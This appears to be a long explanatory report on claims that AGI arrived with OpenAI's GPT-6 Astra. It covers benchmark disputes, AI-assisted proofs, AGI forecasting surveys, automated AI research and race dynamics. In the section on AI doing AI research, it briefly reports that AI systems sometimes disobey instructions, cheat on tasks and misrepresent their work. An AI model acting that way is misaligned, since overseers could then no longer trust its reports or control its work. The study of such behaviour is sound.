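On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to the Free Press Journal, he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way. Nvidia makes its money from selling these chips, so he had an obvious financial reason to say they had produced AGI.

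OpenAI as a company called Astra state of the art in several fields, but *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) pointed out the next day that it had not officially declared that it had built AGI. Sam Altman had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

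Brockman's remark about how people will look back on Astra is a prediction that nobody can check yet. He did claim that AGI exists when he said "we're there," and so did Huang in his post. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, so anyone who wants to assess these claims has to supply one.

### What do Astra's scores show?

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original version. Astra also scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions that specialists wrote on subjects from classics to chemistry.

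No single person knows enough to do well on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam, and few mathematicians could solve more than a handful of the FrontierMath problems. By Chen and colleagues' standard, these scores are more than enough evidence of depth. But both tests consist of clearly stated questions with definite answers, so they do not show whether Astra can decide which question is worth asking or improve at a job over several months. Its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of flexibility.

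In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, object that OpenAI quietly changed several published results after the launch. It revised Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the website. Reuel and Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different settings and reporting the best result. The ARC-AGI-3 change may be fairly innocent, because ARC Prize itself published both scores, for different reasoning settings. Reporting the higher one is still a form of picking the best result, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion about AGI.

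The choice of test matters much more. OpenAI measured a 4.2% hallucination rate for Astra on its own test, while the company Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures can be right, because Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that doesn't get the answer right gives a false one instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Live Science also reports that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. On 7 September Artificial Analysis released a revised index, in which Astra tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1. If changing the tests can alter a model's ranking that much in a few days, neither version of the index is much use for deciding whether the model is an AGI.

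### The Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, meaning that some quantity such as its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours and took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step of a proof.

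The announcement came within days of the claims about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Astra only helped to formalise and verify the proof afterwards. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several.

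The result is also narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid that an outside force keeps pushing. The official problem includes this version, but most people mean the version without a force when they mention the problem, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been making progress on closely related equations, and he says OpenAI began its run after it heard about his progress. OpenAI says it has ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its coding tool.

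OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of its results, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the two do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of Lemma 8.6, where OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The Lean check therefore does not guarantee that the paper's argument is right. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the written proof needs a separate check.

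### Tests that nobody has given Astra

The AGI Society, which runs a conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. It lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. The comparison also includes the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot has to earn a university degree alongside human students.

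The comparison shows that the September evidence covered little of what people have meant by general intelligence. The society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. That Astra hasn't taken some tests doesn't mean it would fail them, and the robot tests matter only if AGI needs a body.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales also thinks the evidence is too narrow, because ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. He is sure researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but whether such a failure would matter depends on the standard for AGI. Walsh is asking whether Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities, and Chen and colleagues would say that no one person has all of them either.

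Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to the standard instead. She says AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, and smarter at what. She does not think Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a better reason to suspend judgement than to conclude that Astra is not an AGI.

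### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of a corporate takeover of a scientific question. He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on for a bet at the end of 2024. In brief, an AI system would have to:

- watch a new film and explain its plot, characters and their motives
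- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
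- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Marcus and Brundage said that success on at least eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus wrote, in remarks about Astra copied in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than commercial ones. The mismatch that Hansen's team found points to a risk in the last task, which requires a translation that is faithful as well as valid.

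*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the research firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. It also notes that Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' less demanding definition. The objection is fair if a system must pass the test to count as AGI. Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, and a system would have to do at least one of them to reach eight, so hardly any human could pass. But Marcus and Brundage said only that eight successes would be enough to show generality. A system could fail their test and still be an AGI, so failure can't justify a confident claim that AGI hasn't been reached.

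### New results since October

The best new evidence that AGI has been reached comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI said that an unreleased model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematical foundations. Proving this is half of another of the Clay Institute's problems. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, although they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

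Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which accepted every step. People also have to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the Riemann hypothesis, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found that nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was nonetheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

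On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force, which would be the stronger Navier-Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the proof, and some of the numerical evidence it depends on was still unpublished.

These results weaken an argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They had dismissed AI's successes with open problems as fast recombination of known techniques, often on problems that were unsolved mainly because they were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is famous. Their point about recombination may still hold for Yang-Mills, where the model built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

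The Riemann proof was also joint work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me". The proof is therefore strong evidence of Claude's depth in mathematics, but it shows less clearly what Claude would have done alone. Understanding AI suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

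Data from ordinary work give some support to that suspicion. In the November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real tasks inside those companies than benchmarks imply. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

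### Astra under the main definitions

The table applies the main definitions to the version of Astra released in September. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.) "Not tested" means no published result covers the whole definition, even if some results cover part of it.

| Definition | Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: enough breadth and depth, by the standard of individual people | Met | They thought that weaker models had already met it |
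| Chollet and ARC Prize: learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not tested | Astra matched people on small games, but not on the full range of skills |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Not tested | Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it has no human-level threshold |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Not tested | It requires the median skilled adult's level on most non-physical tasks, but nobody has settled the list of tasks |
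| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Not tested | A pass is very unlikely, because it requires full marks for lasting memory and for not inventing facts |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties compared with a sample of adults | Not tested | Several of the tests did not exist when they wrote, and they set no pass mark |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met on published results | Astra fully completed fewer than half of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and it cannot do physical work |
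| HLMI: does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not met | Astra fails many office tasks as well as all physical ones |
| Turing test | Not tested | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not tested | Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one |

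## When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts for AGI differ by decades. In October 2026, two-thirds of the researchers in a small poll thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. In the latest large survey of the field, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2098. Much of the difference comes from the surveys' different definitions of AGI.

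The small poll, by the news site Cybernews, asked 103 researchers about a fairly undemanding definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the combined total of about two-thirds by about nine percentage points. More than half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents either expected that breakthrough within five years or gave inconsistent answers.

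### One survey, two dates

The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. Each respondent gave three estimates for a milestone, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the fitting and averaging both require judgement calls, so a single year looks more exact than it is.

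Some respondents estimated when machines would reach HLMI, which covers every task. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls "full automation of labor". The table shows the years by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of happening.

| Answers collected | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
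| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do the surgeon's job too. The forecast date for all jobs should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet in every round it has been more than half a century later. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

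Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The other question came after several about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Respondents also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

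Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but some may still have answered about when businesses would adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. If people reviewing the survey could misread the question, some respondents probably did too.

Having to think about real jobs before giving the later date may not have made people's forecasts more reliable. The largest group of jobs they named as the last to be automated, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since improved fastest.

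Even the HLMI date depends on how the researchers asked for it. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2040. The other half estimated the chance within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

The latest round was published in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents had not seen a model like GPT-6 Astra, so the 2042 date is better evidence of what the field believed in 2024 than of what it believes now.

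### Who answers

Forecasters sometimes give similar dates for AGI even when one definition is less demanding than another. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated when machines would be able to do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost exactly the date given in the surveys of 2016 and 2022 for machines that could do every task. Respondents may have had a rough idea of "human-level AI" in mind and paid little attention to the details of the definition.

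Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. A survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2040, about twenty years earlier than AI Impacts found in 2016. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most-cited researchers in AI. People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it achievable, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

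Staff at AI companies are now among the more optimistic forecasters. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, as did 5% of American workers about theirs. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few AI company staff, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues from which its respondents are recruited.

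### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI every month. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes the panel's members as leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with very good forecasting records. The institute also reports separate results for "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well on earlier forecasting questions about many subjects.

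In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The institute's definition is demanding. It requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant would still not qualify if it were only an average architect.

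These dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For an expert with exactly these views, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% after 2050, in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

The question was also about what most panellists would agree on, not directly about whether AGI would exist. In an earlier round, the institute reported the answer to another question as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had in fact predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that rapid progress had happened. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected. Someone could make that prediction while being certain that progress would be slow, if they expected 23% of their colleagues to get it wrong. For AGI, the wording probably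 pushes the date later, since a panel could take years to agree that a system qualifies.

### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. It defines AGI by a list of tests that a single system must pass, rather than leaving the decision to a panel. On 26 July 2026 it gave the dates below, each based on forecasts from more than 1,700 people.

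| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, including images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Get 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, and beat 75% of students in a school mathematics exam | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
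| Other skills | Explore the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of programming interview problems, and assemble a detailed model car with a robot |
| Forecast date | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Most of the "weakly general" tests would be easy for current models, so the date may depend on when someone gives one system all the tests under the exact conditions required, which no company has much reason to do. The second question is harder mainly because it requires building a model car, but a robot's success at that would not show that AI can do most jobs.

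The 2032 date is about 18 years earlier than the expert panel's, but it refers to a much less demanding milestone, so the two forecasts are compatible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the website's forecasts dropped from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even with the robot requirement.

### From task lengths to an automated coder

Forecasters can also measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from METR's time horizons and estimates when they will be long enough for an "automated coder". By the group's definition, AI reaches this level when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

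A very simple version of the calculation is:

months needed = D × log₂(H ÷ h)

- h is the current horizon.
- H is the horizon that an automated coder would need.
- D is the number of months in which the horizon doubles.

METR's March 2026 figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is a reasonable starting point. If the horizon at 80% success was a quarter of that, h is 4 hours. The table shows when the horizon would reach three possible values of H if it doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, or every four months, as a more recent estimate suggests.

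| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Spring 2030 | Spring 2033 |

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, but because horizons are growing exponentially, a tenfold error in estimating the required horizon changes the forecast date by only one to two years. Errors in the doubling time matter about as much.

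The group's actual model also includes the growth of computing power and the number of researchers, and allows for AI speeding up the research that improves AI. If that speed-up made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, and the first took four months, the horizon would reach a working year in spring 2028 instead of early 2029. The 10% figure is illustrative, but it shows how much the date depends on research speed-up, which is harder to measure than task length.

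In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had concluded that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had put automated coding in early 2027, so its dates have moved later and then earlier within a year.

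The model's main weakness is that it relies on well-defined programming tasks. If AI is improving more slowly at real work inside AI companies, as Naam's figures suggest, the relevant doubling time may be longer than four months.

An automated coder would also not be an AGI under most definitions. It could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be unable to manage a hotel or choose which experiment to run. The AI Futures Project has a separate, later milestone for AI that matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To get quickly from the first milestone to the second, AI would have to take over research as well as coding, so that each system helped build a better one.

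Researchers disagree most about this step. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually develop AI on their own, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

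The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report also gives a reason to expect delays. Researchers may have to wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, and faster coding would not remove that wait.

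### Trends without a finish line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it does not rely on one kind of task. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without this training had improved by about 6 points a year.

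Extending the line gives a score of about 170 at the start of 2027, and Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the next record-setting model at that date would score between 166 and 176. The method has done well so far. The line, fitted to models released up to June, gave a score of 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra came out, and Astra scored 167.

However, the index doesn't define a score for AGI or even for an average person. The line would reach 180 in late 2027 and 250 in 2032, but the data give no reason to equate AGI with either score. A system could also keep scoring higher without gaining an ability that the benchmarks don't test, such as learning a job over several months.

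Trends can also break. Someone who extended the older line in September 2024 would have predicted a score of about 145 for September 2026, more than 20 points too low. A new method could cause another break like that, while a shortage of money or chips could slow progress.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a clearer target, AI's success rate on text-based work tasks. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers to more than 6,000 of these tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. The paper projects that if recent trends continue, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. But success only requires work of "minimally sufficient quality", and the researchers chose only tasks suited to a language model,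 so even a 97% success rate would not amount to AGI.

### How good have past forecasts been?

People who distrust all these dates usually cite a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever the decade. That is close enough to be exciting, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check.

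Critics often also conclude from the 2012 study that expertise doesn't improve predictions. Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, describing objections by the philosopher Émile Torres, reports that the experts' predictions were no more accurate than the public's. Armstrong and Sotala had found the two groups' predictions indistinguishable, which is not the same as measuring their accuracy. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced even that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The study is still good evidence that people have predicted AGI badly, but it isn't good evidence that expertise is worthless.

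Many computer scientists in the 1972 survey correctly predicted that human-level AI would take more than fifty years.

More recently, forecasters have often expected specific achievements later than they happened, particularly in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

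The forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were no better. Researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing math problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's, within 27 years, or by 2050. The Navier-Stokes and Riemann results came in 2026. Even if some of this year's proofs turn out to be flawed or owe a lot to the mathematicians involved, 27 years now looks much too long. Researchers also expected machines to be able to wire a new house (17 years) before they could prove theorems good enough for a top journal (22 years), but the opposite seems to have happened.

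Forecasts that AI would soon match or surpass people at everything have tended to be too early. Simon and Minsky made this kind of mistake decades ago. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. Two years later, in April 2026, the best agents still failed at the great majority of freelance projects.

These errors would make sense if AI masters clearly defined problems faster than experts expect but takes longer to acquire the other abilities that general intelligence requires. If so, a surprising result in mathematics is a good reason to expect more surprises in mathematics, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AI that can do every job. But there are too few examples to be sure of this pattern. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the field lacks resolved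 forecasts that could be used to check how reliable any forecaster is.

The dates for AGI given by surveys, forecasting websites and models of computing power have mostly moved closer to the present. This suggests that forecasters were too slow to take earlier progress into account. If they can tell that next year's evidence will make their dates earlier, they should move the dates now. But past revisions are not a good reason to expect more of them, since forecasters may already have corrected for their earlier caution.

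### What forecasters have to gain

Some company leaders predict that AGI is one to four years away. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Company leaders have an incentive to predict AGI soon because it helps them raise money for data centres and recruit people who want to work on something historic. Groups that warn about AI can also get more attention and funding if the danger seems close.

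Sceptics have interests too. A researcher who has spent years arguing that language models are a dead end would lose some of their reputation if one became an AGI. Companies that want to avoid regulation may also benefit from the belief that dangerous systems are decades away.

These interests don't show who is wrong. Employees of AI companies may be optimistic because they own shares, or because they use unreleased models every day and know something outsiders don't. A better way to judge forecasters is to compare the dates they predict with what happens. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder will be testable in 2028, but the panel's date for AGI may not be testable for more than twenty years.

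## Why would the prospect of AGI make developers race?

Forecasters pay so much attention to the automated coder because it might help build its own successor. The same possibility is the main reason to think the first developer to reach AGI would gain far more than the second. On this view, once AI can do AI research, it speeds up further research, and the first developer to reach that point builds a lead that rivals cannot close. A developer that finds this plausible has a reason to move faster, or to spend less on safety, to keep a rival from getting there first. Researchers call this kind of competition "race dynamics".

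There is good evidence that AI can do part of AI research, mixed evidence that this would make the research progressively faster, and almost no evidence that the leading developer would stay ahead. But developers may race if they believe this reasoning, even if it is wrong.

### Can AI do AI research?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that AI can automate AI research and development. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Elsewhere, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for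 a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

Anthropic was measuring its own work, and workshops usually accept weaker papers than the conferences that host them. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a research project but abandoned their ideas too soon. AI can apparently do much of AI research, but not yet all of it.

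### Would the research speed itself up?

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this does not follow, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If each generation of AI does research twice as fast, but the next improvement takes three times as much research, progress slows even with no people involved.

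Arguments about recursive self-improvement often go wrong because people use the term differently, as two of the paper's authors point out in a research note for METR (2026). Some apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, which has existed for years. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. For this to happen, the feedback must satisfy:

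a × b × c > 1

- a is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to reach the same ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a is about 1.
- b is the proportional increase in research effort that a company gets when its models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
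- c measures how strongly the index responds to efficiency. Data on past models suggest about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

With these values, b has to be more than about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, would have to increase the company's research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

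Suppose a company hires enough people to increase its research effort by 10%. In time its algorithms become 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.65 points to its models' score. If each point is worth 9% more research effort, the better models add nearly 6%. The next round adds about 3.4%, and the rounds keep shrinking, so the total gain levels off at roughly 24%. If each point were worth 15%, each round would be about as large as the one before, and at anything higher the rounds would grow.

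The 9% is an average, so it is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. If Claude doubled the engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they also think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The feedback is probably still too weak to cause an explosion, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

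A bottleneck could limit even strong feedback, as one may have limited the effect of AI coding tools on software releases. If AI could improve only one of two equally expensive parts of training, it could at most halve the total cost. Computing power may be a more serious limit, since a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work besides final training runs.

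Chan and colleagues are more confident that an explosion is possible, but they mainly consider what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. At that point, an explosion depends largely on whether the return to research, the a in the formula above, is greater than 1. This number is poorly measured, but Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. If it stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If it were exactly 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, progress would continue at a steady rate, and if it were below 1, progress would gradually slow.

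More data may not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same results differently. The companies also hold most of the relevant data. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, competitive pressure may make each company reluctant to share figures on how far it has automated its research.

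An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin with tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A company could therefore win that race without having an AGI.

### Would the first developer stay ahead?

Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. This is conjecture, since no developer has yet achieved a self-sustaining acceleration. Past leads have not lasted long. They cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones.

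If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. But rivals could go through the same acceleration four months later, so the lead would last only if the leader were able and willing to stop them in that time, for example by disabling their computers. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

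### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, simply assume that the first AI will be very powerful, and work out how much safety the competing teams would give up to build it. Their model has these parts:

- Each of n teams has a skill level, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
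- The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
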